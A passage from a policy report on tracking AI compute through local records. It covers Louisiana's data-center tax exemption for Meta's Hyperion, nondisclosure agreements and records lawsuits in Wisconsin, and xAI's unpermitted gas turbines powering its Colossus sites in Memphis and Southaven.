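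Computing hardware typically costs about $30 billion per gigawatt of IT power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. Each percentage point of sales tax that a state waives therefore saves the buyer about $300 million per gigawatt. Louisiana's combined state and local rate is 9.56 percent, according to an estimate by Sherwood News quoted in Fortune (2026), so the exemption would save the buyer about $2.9 billion on the first set of hardware for one gigawatt.

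Louisiana's exemption statute, *RS 47:305.73*, explicitly covers replacements and upgrades. The exemption lasts 20 years, and Louisiana Economic Development (LED) can extend it by ten. An owner that replaces all its hardware every five years would buy four sets in the first 20 years.

| Hardware purchased | Value of each percentage point waived | Value at 9.56 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 GW, first set | $300 million | $2.9 billion |
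| 1 GW, four sets over 20 years | $1.2 billion | $11.5 billion |
| 5 GW, first set | $1.5 billion | $14.3 billion |

These figures are based on constant hardware prices per gigawatt and don't discount future savings. They are well above the Sherwood estimate for Hyperion, which was $3.3 billion on about $35 billion of chips and predates the latest expansion. At Epoch AI's price, hardware for 5 GW would cost about $150 billion, about three times the $50 billion Meta has announced. Either that commitment leaves out much of the hardware or it covers only part of the planned capacity.

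The state has no estimate of its own. *Louisiana tightens data center tax break requirements* (Mckendry, 2026) reports that the state's revenue department said it lacked the historical data to make one. Senator Morris replied that the state was gaining revenue and pointed to the increase in Richland Parish. Construction has raised sales tax receipts there enough for the parish schools to give staff record supplemental payments. But whether Louisiana gains overall depends on what Meta would have done without the exemption.

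To qualify for the exemption, an operator has to promise only 50 permanent jobs and $200 million of investment, and the statute does not cap the tax savings. When Meta raised its commitment from $10 billion to more than $50 billion, the exemption's value could also rise without another legislative vote.

### Did the tax break bring Hyperion to Louisiana?

Economists call a project inframarginal if the company would have chosen the same place without the incentive. The evidence on how often this happens is mixed. *Evaluating State and Local Business Incentives* (Slattery and Zidar, 2020) reviews work by Timothy Bartik, who argues that most deals are inframarginal, and an earlier study by Slattery, which found that incentives affect where the largest establishments go. A third study found that tax exemptions had limited effects within New York State.

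The political scientist Nathan Jensen examined Chapter 313, a Texas program that let school districts cut property taxes on large projects. Jensen concluded that only 15 percent of the participating firms would have invested in another state without it, according to Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*. Many companies had paid the school district to secure the deal, and Jensen reasoned that a company able to hand back so much could not have needed the tax break. Texas Observer's *Texas Spent $4.4 Billion Luring Businesses* reported an objection from the head of a business-funded tax research group, who said this reasoning assumes its conclusion. The objection has some force, because a company might share part of a tax break and still need the rest, so the 15 percent could be too low.

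Neither study is about data centers, and Hyperion's subsidy per job is far outside the usual range. In Slattery and Zidar's data, the average firm-specific subsidy was $160 million for 1,500 promised jobs, or about $107,000 per job. Dividing the Sherwood estimate by the 500 jobs Meta first promised gives $6.6 million per job. Slattery and Zidar also found that poor places offer larger incentives and pay more per job, and Riegel describes this part of Louisiana as having few jobs and high poverty.

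The Carnegie model fits the Louisiana case more closely. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated the lifetime value of a 100 MW AI data center under different conditions. For an American site worth about $10 billion, losing typical state tax incentives would cost $338 million, or about 3 percent of its value, while a one-year delay would cost about $550 million. By these estimates, a company should give up the tax break if that gets its chips running seven or eight months sooner. Phillips-Robins and colleagues advise governments to compete on speed rather than tax breaks.

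The model is limited here because it uses mostly public data and its authors built it mainly to compare countries, whose construction times differ by up to 20 months. Neighboring states may differ much less. Alabama, Arkansas, Mississippi and Texas all had data center tax breaks before Louisiana did, and Entergy's sister companies supply power in three of the four. If Meta could have had similar land and electricity in a neighboring state, savings of a few percent of the project's value might well have determined its choice.

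The participants' disclosures fit this reading. Meta called the exemption a condition, and the revenue secretary called it "the deal breaker". But a company has reason to say so whether or not it is true, and Meta had picked out the Richland site before it asked for the exemption. Meta publicly attributed its choice to infrastructure, a reliable grid, a business-friendly climate and community partners. Still, Louisiana was charging a tax that its neighbors had waived, so the exemption probably did help it win the original campus. It seems less likely that the expansion needed the exemption, because by 2026 Meta had land, buildings under way and a utility planning power plants for it, and would have lost time by starting again elsewhere.

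Nationally, tax breaks probably have little effect on frontier compute. Most states exempt data center equipment from sales tax, so many that a cost model by Epoch AI sets the tax at zero. A state without an exemption is at a disadvantage, but because nearly all states have one, the exemptions mostly cancel out. Without them, companies would probably have built similar campuses and paid the tax, giving more weight to power and speed when choosing sites.

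Louisiana has started to ask for more in return for the tax exemption. Since the fall of 2026, data centers have been able to get it only by invitation, and developers have to give their expected electricity demand, investment, jobs and water use in a 17-page application. Companies also have to report their progress to LED, though Mckendry notes that the application doesn't specify how often or set uniform penalties for broken promises. A state that waives tax on every server could also ask how many chips a company is installing. That information would be closer to what national tracking needs than anything in New Carlisle's approval records. The exemption statute doesn't require companies to disclose it, but LED can add any conditions it considers appropriate.

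## Confidentiality agreements and public records in Wisconsin

In Wisconsin, local officials signed NDAs directly with developers, whereas most of the Louisiana NDAs that reporters found were with that state's recruiting agency. Wisconsin residents then used the state's public-records law to find out what officials had kept from them. In January 2026, developers were building or proposing seven large data center projects in Wisconsin, together worth more than $57 billion. Wisconsin Watch (2026), a nonprofit newsroom, found NDAs for four of them.

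### Five agreements

Meta is building a $1 billion campus in Beaver Dam, a city of 16,000 northeast of Madison. On December 1, 2023, the nonprofit that serves as the city's economic development arm signed an NDA with Balloonist LLC, a shell company. The agreement mentioned only a "project" and barred the nonprofit from revealing that the project existed.

In July 2024 the city council voted 12–0 for a preliminary agreement with a second shell company, Degas LLC. In November the council created a tax increment district, an area where the extra property tax from new development pays for that development's infrastructure or incentives. The agendas and minutes of the two meetings don't mention a data center.

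Residents first heard of a "potential data center project" in February 2025. A news report named Meta as the likely company that April, and Meta confirmed it late in the year. The nonprofit's leader, Trent Campbell, told Wisconsin Watch that for months nobody knew whether the project would go ahead, and that the city had been as open as it could be. That uncertainty explains the early silence better than the later silence, because the council had already voted twice by November 2024.

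Kertscher (2026), in *Wisconsin communities face scrutiny over data center secrecy beyond use of NDAs*, added a fifth agreement, in the town of Beloit.

| Place | NDA signed | Other party | First public news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver Dam | December 2023 | Balloonist LLC | February 2025 |
| Menomonie | February 2024 | Balloonist LLC | July 2025 |
| Kenosha | May 2024 | Microsoft | About November 2024 |
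| Town of Beloit | February 2025 | Cambrin LLC | March 2026 |
| Janesville | September 2025 | – | July 2025 |

In Menomonie, the council changed its land-use ordinance two months after the city signed a confidentiality agreement. The new text defined "warehousing" to include data centers, which helped clear the way for a $1.6 billion project. Residents did not hear about the project for another 15 months. After they objected, the mayor put it on hold, and in January 2026 the council reversed the definition.

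Janesville, by contrast, signed an NDA two months after it announced that developers had approached it about a data center and issued a request for proposals. Its residents have known about the project from the start, though they may not know every term under negotiation.

Wisconsin's records law gives everyone a right to "the greatest possible information regarding the affairs of government", but exempts trade secrets. Wisconsin Examiner's *Suit Seeks to Force PSC to Release Data Center Electricity Demand* (2025) pointed out that it is unclear how a company could enforce an NDA against that law. The main effect of an NDA is probably to stop officials from volunteering information.

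NDAs may be even more common in Virginia, which has far more data centers. Eric Bonds and Viktor Newby found them in 25 of the 31 localities there with an existing, approved or proposed data center, according to AI Now Institute's *NDAs*.

### Secrecy without an NDA

Port Washington, north of Milwaukee, refused to sign a nondisclosure agreement for a $15 billion campus that Vantage Data Centers is developing with OpenAI and Oracle. Mayor Ted Neitzke boasted about the refusal at a public forum on January 28, 2026. The same day, the city was in court for withholding records about the campus.

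Lynde Uihlein, a philanthropist who lives nearby, asked in August 2025 for the city's communications with the developer. After nearly three months without a reply, she sued. The city then handed over emails but left out the attachments, including a draft development agreement, because she hadn't specifically asked for them. Michael Beaster, another opponent of the project, got the same answer to a separate request.

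Judge Adam Gerol rejected this reading of the law at the January hearing. He later refused to shield the mayor and the city clerk from questioning under oath (Wisconsin Newspaper Association, *Port Washington mayor, clerk ordered to testify in records case*). In November 2026 a judge ruled that the city had broken the records law (Calvi, 2026, *Port Washington data center*). The ruling included damages for the neighbor who had sued over the delay and omissions (Gaul, 2026, *Port Washington neighbors say data center records ruling against city validates their concerns*).

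This was a clear legal win for openness, but the city didn't release the attachments until February 2026, two months after construction began and too late to affect the project.

Officials in DeForest, a suburb of Madison, also kept quiet without an NDA. The village president said at a November 2025 meeting that board members had learned of the developer QTS's $12 billion proposal only in the previous couple of weeks. Emails that opponents obtained showed that village staff had been planning with QTS since March, and that the developer had offered trustees private meetings about ten weeks before the president spoke. In January 2026, the village declared the project not feasible.

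Microsoft withdrew a proposal for a data center in Caledonia, a village in Racine County, in October 2025 after residents objected. Three months later it announced another 15 data centers, worth $13 billion, at its existing complex in Mount Pleasant, in the same county. Microsoft may have planned that expansion anyway, but the withdrawal did not stop it from adding compute nearby.

### The same figure from two utilities

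On October 1, 2025, Midwest Environmental Advocates, a nonprofit law center, asked the Public Service Commission of Wisconsin for unredacted copies of two documents about the power supply for new data centers. Both had the electricity demand blacked out. One concerned the Port Washington data center, which the utility We Energies will supply, and the other concerned Meta's site in Beaver Dam, in Alliant Energy's territory.

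Schulz (2025) reported in *Group sues PSC over Meta data center energy records* that the commission released the Port Washington document on November 17, which showed a request to connect a 1,300 MW facility. The commission withheld the Beaver Dam figure as a trade secret.

This comes unusually close to a natural experiment for a public records dispute, because the same group asked the same agency for the same kind of number on the same day, under the same law. According to the group, commission staff said they had asked for unredacted versions, but only the Port Washington figure was released. The outcome therefore probably depended more on whether a company insisted on secrecy than on the number itself.

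Meta may have had a slightly better case for confidentiality than Vantage. Meta is building for its own use, so its demand reveals more about its plans than a developer's demand reveals about any one tenant's. But the difference is small, because the public already knew that OpenAI and Oracle were behind Vantage's Port Washington campus.

The law center sued the commission in December. Its legal fellow, Michael Greif, argued that a trade secret must have independent economic value under Wisconsin law, and that the release of the Port Washington figure was perhaps the best evidence that the claimed secret in this case had no such value. The case was still pending in May 2026, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *With Sharp Criticism, Regulators Approve Electric Rates For Facebook-Meta Data Center* (2026).

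By then the power demand had become public through a regulatory filing. Alliant needed the commission's approval for its power contract with Degas, and had blacked out both the demand and the length of the contract in its filing. On February 26 Michael Newmark, the administrative law judge in the case, told Alliant to file again with fewer redactions, which it did the next day. The amended contract showed a demand of 220 MW and a term of ten years.

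The public therefore has the figure but no ruling on whether it was a trade secret. Another company can make the same claim about its own demand, and opponents will have to contest it again.

Publication did not visibly harm either project. Vantage began construction in Port Washington the month after the 1,300 MW figure came out, and in March 2026 Meta was seeking to add a second data center in Beaver Dam. Alliant had argued that it needed confidentiality to "attract and accommodate" Meta in competition with other states. But both companies had committed to their sites before publication, so these two cases can't show whether an earlier release would have driven a company away.

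Some redactions in Wisconsin's utility cases hide information that is already public. Microsoft's name was blacked out in one commission filing, although President Biden had publicly announced the company's role at the site in 2024, according to WBA Newsroom's *Data center secrecy is unacceptable*.

The commission approved Alliant's contract, with changes, on May 7. All three commissioners criticized the secrecy (Redman, 2026, *Public Service Commission criticizes Meta lack of transparency, approves data center contract*), but they reasoned that the campus would open in 2027 with or without a special contract, so refusing it could leave other customers with less protection. They also ordered Alliant to propose standard rates for data centers of 100 MW or more, which would replace separately negotiated contracts.

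Standard rates let the public see a utility's terms for serving data centers, but they don't automatically reveal how much power each one would need. According to a later Wisconsin Watch story (2026), one commissioner said there was evidence of 12 more potential data centers in Alliant's territory. That count is useful to anyone trying to track compute, but it would be far more useful with locations and sizes.

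### Court orders on water

In 2025, Midwest Environmental Advocates sued the city of Racine to obtain the projected water use of the first phase of Microsoft's Mount Pleasant complex. The group says it got the information two days later. The quick release suggests that the city had no strong legal reason to withhold the information, but it seems to have taken a group with lawyers to get it.

A Virginia judge ordered the release of similar records, according to the Roanoke Rambler's *Google Strives To Keep Data Center Water Use Secret After Judge Orders Records Released*. Officials at a local water authority had blacked out the expected water use of a possible Google data center in Botetourt County, calling it proprietary. The founder of a local news site sued without a lawyer, paying $86 in filing fees, and won.

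A Google director said in an affidavit that competitors could use water figures to work out the campus's size, design and possible expansion. The plaintiff replied that Google already publishes water use for each of its data centers. The authority also promised to publish actual use once Google became a customer, but Judge Leisa Ciaffone wrote that information released "when the ink is dry on the deal is useless". She ruled that Google did not own an estimate of how much public water it would receive. The authority indicated it would appeal.

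In Colorado, Denver Water and Colorado Springs Utilities made a different argument for withholding records of water use at several data center addresses from *Business Insider*. They said that anyone could calculate a customer's bill by multiplying the water used by the published rate, and that the law protects the bill as personal financial information. Roberts reports in *Judges in Denver and El Paso County order disclosure* that two judges rejected this argument on the same day and awarded the news organization its legal fees. Eight other Colorado utilities had released the same kind of records without objecting.

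These rulings probably don't settle the Wisconsin dispute, because the judges interpreted other states' laws and none decided whether a data center's electricity demand is a trade secret.

### What the released facts reveal about compute

Electricity demand is the most useful of these facts for tracking compute. New Carlisle has about 790 H100-equivalents for each megawatt of IT power. At that ratio, 220 MW would support roughly 170,000 H100-equivalents in Beaver Dam, and 1,300 MW would support about a million in Port Washington. Both estimates are rough because they ignore cooling and other overhead, which would lower the totals, and newer chips, which could raise them considerably.

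A tracker's choice of megawatt figure also matters. A May 2026 list from UW-Madison Extension (2026), the university's public outreach service, gives 902 MW for Port Washington, well below the 1,300 MW in the utility's request, and 400 MW for Beaver Dam, almost twice the 220 MW in Meta's contract. A grid request may include later phases that a company never builds, while a contract may cover only the first phase. Meta's plan for a second data center might explain part of the Beaver Dam gap.

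The names of shell companies can also help link projects. Balloonist signed the NDAs in both Beaver Dam and Menomonie, which suggests that the same company was behind both projects. Someone who collected NDAs from many cities could find links that residents of any one city would miss.

Records that omit the words "data center" can still hint at a project's power demand. The Beloit documents describe "Project Corn Maze", with 700,000 square feet of buildings in its first stage and 50 employees. Meta's Beaver Dam campus has the same floor area, so around 200 MW is a reasonable first guess, though a utility filing would be far more reliable.

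Water use is a weaker guide to a campus's size than Google's affidavit implies, because it also depends on the cooling design. Evaporative cooling uses much more water than circulating the same coolant in a closed loop. Project Blue near Tucson sharply cut its expected water use by changing its cooling design. A large water figure suggests a large campus, but a small one is weak evidence of size unless the cooling design is also public.

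| Released fact | How it came out | Value for tracking compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1,300 MW request, Port Washington | Records request to regulators | High: approximate maximum size |
| 220 MW contract, Beaver Dam | Judge's order in a rate case | High: size of the contracted load |
| Shell companies' names | NDAs and council records | Moderate: links between projects |
| Floor area, town of Beloit | Records request to the town | Low: rough hint of size |
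| Projected water use, Mount Pleasant | Lawsuit against Racine | Low without the cooling design |
| Tax district costs, Port Washington | City approval and a lawsuit | Almost none |

As in New Carlisle, none of these records shows how many chips there will be or what they will be used for. The public knows that OpenAI is involved in Port Washington from the companies' own statements.

### Developers' reasons for confidentiality

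Developers usually approach a town while they are still comparing sites. Tricia Braun, who directs the Wisconsin Data Center Coalition, an industry group, said a company doesn't want its competitors to know where it is going or how fast. Stacie McDonald, whose marketing firm helps developers talk to residents, said at a conference in November 2026 that nondisclosure agreements also keep competing towns from learning which properties a developer is considering, and protect financing terms, engineering designs and the names of possible tenants (Saxena, 2026, *Nondisclosure Agreements Are Routine. Why Are They Controversial for Data Centers?*).

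The argument about competing sites is reasonable at first but weakens as a developer settles on one place. Braun accepts a limit of this kind and thinks the public should hear about a project once staff have checked zoning, power, water and sewers and the proposal is ready for elected officials to consider. By that standard, Beaver Dam should have told its residents before the council's vote in July 2024, about seven months earlier than it did.

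Prescott Balch, a retired technology executive who helped defeat the Caledonia data center proposal, wants notice well before any vote on a project. For very large projects, Balch has the better argument, because by the time staff have finished their checks, they may also have negotiated most of the terms. A council that has spent a year on a deal is less likely to reject it.

NDAs also probably don't keep much from competitors. McDonald called data center projects the "worst kept secret ever" because workers at the site tell the whole town. A rival company can pay people to read land records and grid filings, but most residents have no reason to look until someone tells them about the project.

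Engineering designs can be trade secrets, which Wisconsin, like Louisiana, already lets agencies withhold without an NDA. A lender's terms are normally private, but the public has an interest in them when a city or a utility's other customers could be left with costs.

Developers' interests conflict with compute tracking most over the naming of tenants. A developer like Vantage could lose a customer by revealing that the two are in talks. But the tenant is often the one who will use the compute, and local approval records rarely name it. Most of the commercial harm from disclosure should disappear once the lease is signed, so a rule could require the name then.

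Officials also worry that a project will go elsewhere if they refuse an NDA, but West Feliciana Parish in Louisiana and Port Washington both got data centers without one. Port Washington is a less clear example than Neitzke made it sound, because OpenAI's partners in the project signed two confidentiality agreements with a state economic development agency.

### Votes, pledges and bills

Port Washington residents challenged the tax incentives for Vantage's data center campus. The city had created a tax increment district to fund about $175 million of infrastructure for the campus. Vantage pays first, and the city reimburses it from the campus's property taxes. An opposition group, Great Lakes Neighbors United, put the total at more than $458 million over 18 years, including interest. The city replied that Vantage was the only taxpayer contributing. Judge Gerol dismissed the group's lawsuit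 in September 2026 (Schulz, 2026, *Judge dismisses lawsuit challenging Port Washington data center TID*).

In April 2026, 66 percent of voters approved an ordinance that requires a referendum on any new district with project costs or a base value of more than $10 million. Business groups sued, arguing that the rule would harm employers and economic development. *Judge Dismisses Suit Opposing Port Washington Residents New Power* (Schulz, 2026) reported that Gerol dismissed that case too, in October, though the groups can still appeal. The ordinance doesn't affect Vantage's district, but the next developer who wants a large incentive in Port Washington will have to explain the project to voters.

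The settlement of another lawsuit over the campus may make more information public. The Sierra Club (2026) had challenged the state's decision to issue permits without a full environmental impact statement. Under the October settlement, Wisconsin's Department of Natural Resources must review the environmental effects of data centers across the state.

Companies have responded to anger about NDAs. In March 2026 Microsoft said it would stop using them with local governments and try to end those already in force. It will still use them when it buys land, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Microsoft Ends Secrecy Deals With Local Governments on Data Centers* (2026). Amazon made a similar promise in October, days after Democrats on the House Judiciary Committee questioned the practice. OpenAI followed in the week of the November midterms, but kept narrow protections for confidential business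 information.

These promises leave large gaps. They don't always cover NDAs signed by a company's partners or contractors, and many AI companies rely on others to build their data centers. At OpenAI's Wisconsin campus, for example, the company's partners signed the two agreements, both with a state agency. A company can also keep its promise and still buy land through a shell company. Saxena's list of companies that have dropped NDAs does not include Meta, which kept information from Beaver Dam's residents for more than a year.

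Legislation would cover every developer, but little has passed. Wisconsin's bill would have banned local governments from signing NDAs with data center developers. Its sponsors said trade secrets would remain protected, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Lawmakers Move To Ban Data Center Gag Orders On Local Officials* (2026). The Wisconsin Data Center Coalition and the state's main business lobby opposed the bill. A Senate committee approved it 4–1 in March 2026, but it died when the session ended that month.

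Miller (2026) reported in *US lawmakers push for AI data center transparency with limited success* that lawmakers in more than a dozen states had introduced bills against these NDAs by August 2026, but only Delaware's had passed the legislature. Business groups were the main obstacle. In Florida, legislators removed an NDA ban from a data center bill after industry groups lobbied against it.

A ban on NDAs wouldn't have helped much in Port Washington or DeForest, where officials withheld information without an NDA. Requiring officials to publish particular facts by a set date would do more. The University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee's Center for Water Policy has proposed a model law that would both ban local NDAs and require disclosure of water and electricity use before any approval.

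Pima County, Arizona, where Project Blue is located, has adopted a rule that all NDAs expire 90 days before a county body votes on a project, at which point the county must disclose every detail. This leaves developers some time to compare sites in private. Under the same rule in Beaver Dam, Meta could have kept the data center secret for about four months after signing the NDA, and residents would have known about it by the spring of 2024.

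## Gas turbines and air permits at xAI's Memphis sites

Public-records laws help residents only when a government office has records to release. In July 2024 the Southern Environmental Law Center, a nonprofit law group, asked the health department of Shelby County, Tennessee, for its records on gas turbines at a new data center in Memphis. The county replied on August 1 that it had no permit applications for the address and no notes of any meeting about the project, although neighbors had already seen the turbines.

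Elon Musk's company xAI built the Colossus data center to train its chatbot, Grok. xAI called it the world's largest AI supercomputer and has since built a second one nearby, Colossus 2. The company powered both partly with gas turbines that had no air permits, first in Memphis and then across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Nearby residents, many of them in historically Black neighborhoods, objected to more smog-forming pollution in an area that already exceeded the federal ozone limit, and later to the noise.

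### Colossus, 2024–2025

An xAI subsidiary, CTC Property LLC, began leasing the Memphis site on March 22, 2024, according to the NAACP's *Complaint* (2026) in its lawsuit against xAI. The public heard about the project on June 5, when the local chamber of commerce announced it. The Southern Environmental Law Center's *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI* says that local officials had been negotiating in private for months and gave few details about the power supply even at the announcement. This is the opponents' account, and it doesn't mention an NDA. The chamber is a privately funded nonprofit that leads economic development in the region, so some of the talks probably went through an organization outside government, as they did in Beaver Dam.

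xAI moved into a former Electrolux factory, which gave it a building but not enough electricity. Colossus went live in July 2024 with a grid connection of only 8 MW, according to Data Center Dynamics, and xAI made up the difference with turbines.

That August, four community and environmental groups asked the health department to investigate. In their letter, *xAI's Turbines Likely Require Air Permits* (Pearson, Adams, Cupples and colleagues, 2024), they counted at least 18 turbines on commercial satellite images. They could identify the four largest from the property line. To identify the other 14, they relied on a news report based on a stranger's reading of satellite images, and they estimated the total capacity at about 100 MW. The NAACP's complaint later gave 16 turbines and 105 MW for the same month, so the groups' capacity estimate was about right.

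xAI applied for its first permit in January 2025, for 15 turbines that it planned to keep. By the end of March it had installed 35, with a capacity of 421 MW. The law center found this out by sending a photographer over the site in a plane. Memphis's mayor, Paul Young, said that only 15 were running, so the law center arranged another flight with a thermal camera. The images showed 33 of the 35 giving off heat, as DeSmog's *xAI Data Center Emits Plumes of Pollution, New Video Shows* (2025) reported. Heat is good evidence that a turbine was on at that moment, though not of how much power it was producing or how long it had been running.

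The Greater Memphis Chamber's *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months* (2025) announced that the first phase of Colossus had become fully operational on May 1, with 150 MW of grid power from a new substation. xAI would remove some of the turbines, but about half of the operating turbines would stay to power a second phase until another substation opened in the fall.

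In June the Southern Environmental Law Center notified xAI, on the NAACP's behalf, that it intended to sue. The county granted the permit for 15 turbines on July 2. A satellite image from the day before showed at least 24 turbines still on the site, according to the law center's *Memphis health leaders grant air permit for xAI data center* (2025).

### The 364-day exemption

Officials had said that xAI could run turbines for up to 364 days without a permit (Fortune, 2025). Pearson and colleagues thought this referred to an exemption for nonroad engines, a legal category that includes some portable machines, and argued that it didn't apply.

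The Clean Air Act's permit rules cover stationary sources, and nonroad engines don't count as stationary. A portable engine can qualify as nonroad if it stays at one site for less than a year and meets other conditions. But an engine covered by the federal performance standards for new equipment can't qualify, however briefly it stays. Those standards cover turbines with a heat input above 10 million British thermal units an hour, including those mounted on vehicles. Each of the four largest turbines at Colossus had a heat input of about 155 million.

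The county never ruled on this argument. The NAACP and another group appealed the July permit, and in December 2025 the county's air pollution board dismissed the appeal 6–1 after a seven-hour hearing. xAI had removed the temporary turbines by then, which counted in its favor, according to the Tri-State Defender. xAI's lawyer called the law on temporary turbines "clear as mud". The health department's lawyer said that the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had told the department in several discussions that such turbines didn't need permits.

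About a month later, the EPA revised its turbine standards and said that portable and temporary turbines do need permits. The agency wrote that an exemption "could leave these engines subject to no emission standards at all" (quoted in Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'*). The opponents' reading had therefore probably been right. The county's mistake is easier to excuse if the EPA really did privately give it the opposite advice.

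### Colossus 2 and the turbines in Mississippi

In March 2025, the chamber announced the second data center, on Tulane Road in Memphis's Whitehaven neighborhood, again without saying how xAI would power it. Records that the Southern Environmental Law Center (2025) obtained in May showed that xAI's consultants were considering 40 to 90 turbines there. On July 16, the day opponents appealed the first permit, an xAI subsidiary called MZX Tech bought the site of a former Duke power plant in Southaven, about a mile from Colossus 2.

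On July 25 xAI told Mississippi's environmental regulator that it believed it could run turbines in Southaven without permits. The regulator agreed four days later, on condition that each turbine stay on its trailer and leave within 12 months. Unlike the county in Tennessee, it relied on an exemption for "mobile sources" in Mississippi's air quality plan, treating a turbine on a flatbed trailer as one.

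The first three turbines arrived on August 1. There were 18 by the end of October and 27 by early January, with a combined capacity of at least 495 MW. xAI's consultants emailed running counts to the regulator, but residents didn't know the numbers. According to the Southern Environmental Law Center, the first public sign of the turbines came in November, when neighbors began to complain about noise.

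Floodlight, a nonprofit newsroom, checked the site independently with a drone. Its reporter got the idea from the law center's flights over Memphis, according to Floodlight's *Inside the reporting*. In late January 2026, nearly two weeks after the EPA's rule, the drone's thermal camera showed 15 unpermitted turbines running. The regulator told Floodlight that the rule left permit decisions to the states and had not changed the exemption.

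That month xAI also applied to build a permanent power plant at the same address. Hundreds of people came to the public hearing, and nobody spoke in favor. The state granted the permit on March 10, eight weeks after the application. It allows 41 turbines with a capacity of 1,200 MW and limits emissions of nitrogen oxides, a main cause of smog, to about 423 tons a year. The NAACP estimates that the 27 temporary turbines, which the new permit doesn't cover, could emit about 1,700 tons a year, which is roughly ten times as much per megawatt. Opponents appealed the permit in April.

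### The lawsuit

The NAACP sued xAI and MZX Tech on April 14, 2026, and in May asked the court to shut down the temporary turbines while the case continued. xAI was still adding turbines. The Next Web's *The US government is defending xAI's polluting turbines* put the total at around 46, based on emails obtained by the law center. Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk's xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026) reported 57 in June. In July, *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported 59, citing regulators' emails.

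The federal government took xAI's side. In June the Justice Department asked to join the case and have it dismissed. The Defense Department called the data center critical to national security (DiGangi, 2026, *DOJ intervenes on behalf of xAI in data center gas turbine lawsuit*). Mississippi's governor warned that a shutdown would disrupt the state's economy. By July the head of the EPA also backed dismissal (Kanu and Wittenberg, 2026, *EPA joins DOJ's legal defense of Musk's xAI*), although the agency's January rule supported the NAACP's reading of the law.

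Judge Debra Brown let the government join the case in October but ruled that it could not end the case on its own, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026). The Justice Department then filed a claim against the NAACP, asking the court to declare that the department has that power (Moltzen, 2026, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*).

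On October 30 Brown also rejected xAI's motion to dismiss. She held that the turbines are not mobile sources under Mississippi's plan and that the regulator's letter to xAI did not bind the court (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). The ruling lets the case proceed but does not decide whether xAI broke the law or must turn off any turbines. xAI expects to finish the permanent plant early in 2027, according to Our Tupelo, so a final judgment may come after it no longer needs the temporary turbines.

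### What the opposition changed

The opponents mainly influenced where xAI generated power and on what terms. At Colossus, xAI went from running 35 turbines with no permit limits to 15 permitted turbines and a limit of 87 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. The law center credits its notice of intent to sue for the removal of the other turbines. But the chamber had announced part of that removal six weeks before the notice, when grid power arrived, so the notice probably sped up the removal more than it caused it. The Memphis City Council also voted to spend 25 percent of the tax revenue from xAI in the communities closest to its sites.

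Opposition in Memphis may also have pushed the turbines for Colossus 2 into Mississippi. xAI's subsidiary bought the Southaven site less than three months after hundreds of people attended a hearing on the first permit, which fits that explanation. But an old power plant site a mile from the data center would have been attractive anyway, and so would a Mississippi regulator that took four days to agree to an exemption. The move did little for people in South Memphis, because the pollution crosses the state line.

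I see no sign that the opposition changed where xAI put its computing or how fast it built. Colossus was running six months before xAI applied for any air permit, and its first phase reached full operation less than a year after the announcement. Colossus 2 went ahead at the announced site, and xAI is planning a third data center in Southaven, even closer to the turbines. Air regulators have authority over the generators but not the chips they power. Tucson's vote on Project Blue also left that campus on the same land.

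xAI also had a strong financial reason not to wait. The Clean Air Act allows penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation, or about $45 million a year, and the NAACP makes three claims. The Carnegie Endowment model that put the cost of a one-year delay at about $550 million for a 100 MW data center implies about $2.7 billion for 495 MW. Even an eight-week wait, the time Mississippi took over the permanent plant's permit, would cost roughly $400 million at that rate. The comparison is crude, and the penalty could be much larger if the court counts violations differently. An order to shut down the turbines would be a more serious threat than the fines, since it could actually slow the computing.

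### What permit records missed

Anyone who tracked xAI's power supply through air permits alone would have been wrong at every stage.

| Date | Site | Permit records | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Colossus | Nothing | At least 18 turbines (satellite images and photographs) |
| April 2025 | Colossus | Application for 15 turbines | 35 turbines, 33 of them hot (aerial and thermal images) |
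| October 2025 | Southaven | Nothing | 18 turbines, at least nine running (aerial and thermal images) |
| January 2026 | Southaven | Application for 41 other turbines | 27 turbines, 15 running (aerial images and a thermal drone) |
| July 2026 | Southaven | Permit for 41 other turbines | 59 temporary turbines (regulators' emails) |

Before a company installs equipment, the public can normally learn from its permit application what the equipment is and how much it will pollute. The exemption removed that step. On-site turbines can also keep part of a data center's power demand out of grid filings.

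Shelby County said it had no written records, so a records request could not have produced a count of the turbines. Mississippi's regulator had detailed emails, including the date each of the first 18 turbines arrived, but the public saw them only after someone asked. A state that wants to exempt temporary turbines could still require operators to report the number and capacity of the machines, and then publish the reports. Reporting would take a company very little time, and it would have given the public most of the information it lacked in Southaven.

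The opponents' monitoring worked well for an effort by volunteers and a few lawyers, but it depended on people knowing where to look. In Southaven, a suburb with homes half a mile from the turbines, the first noise complaints came about three months after the first turbine arrived. Turbines at a remote site might run for much longer before anyone noticed. Even a perfect count of turbines is only a rough guide to compute, because some are spares and the grid and batteries also supply power.

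Permits and thermal images can't show what the chips are being used for, but the dispute over air pollution made some of that information public. According to DiGangi, the Defense Department's filing in support of xAI disclosed that the military had used Grok to fire thousands of missiles in the war with Iran. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026) reported that xAI told an appeals court in October that American forces were relying on Grok for targeting in a current conflict.

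## New York's pause, West Virginia's override and construction limits as AI policy

Mississippi's regulator dealt with xAI's turbines as one company's case, but New York and West Virginia have made rules for every large data center in the state. New York's governor paused some state permits and left local boards their powers, while West Virginia's legislature removed local powers and didn't change state permits. Neither state was trying to make AI safer. A bill in Congress, however, would stop construction nationally until there are safety laws, and it has divided people who worry about advanced AI.

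### New York's pause

Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order 62 on July 14, 2026, giving New York the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers. It covers those that use, or could use, 50 MW or more. According to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026), the Department of Environmental Conservation must hold applications for discretionary permits, the kind it can refuse, unless it had already found them complete. Sites used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care are exempt.

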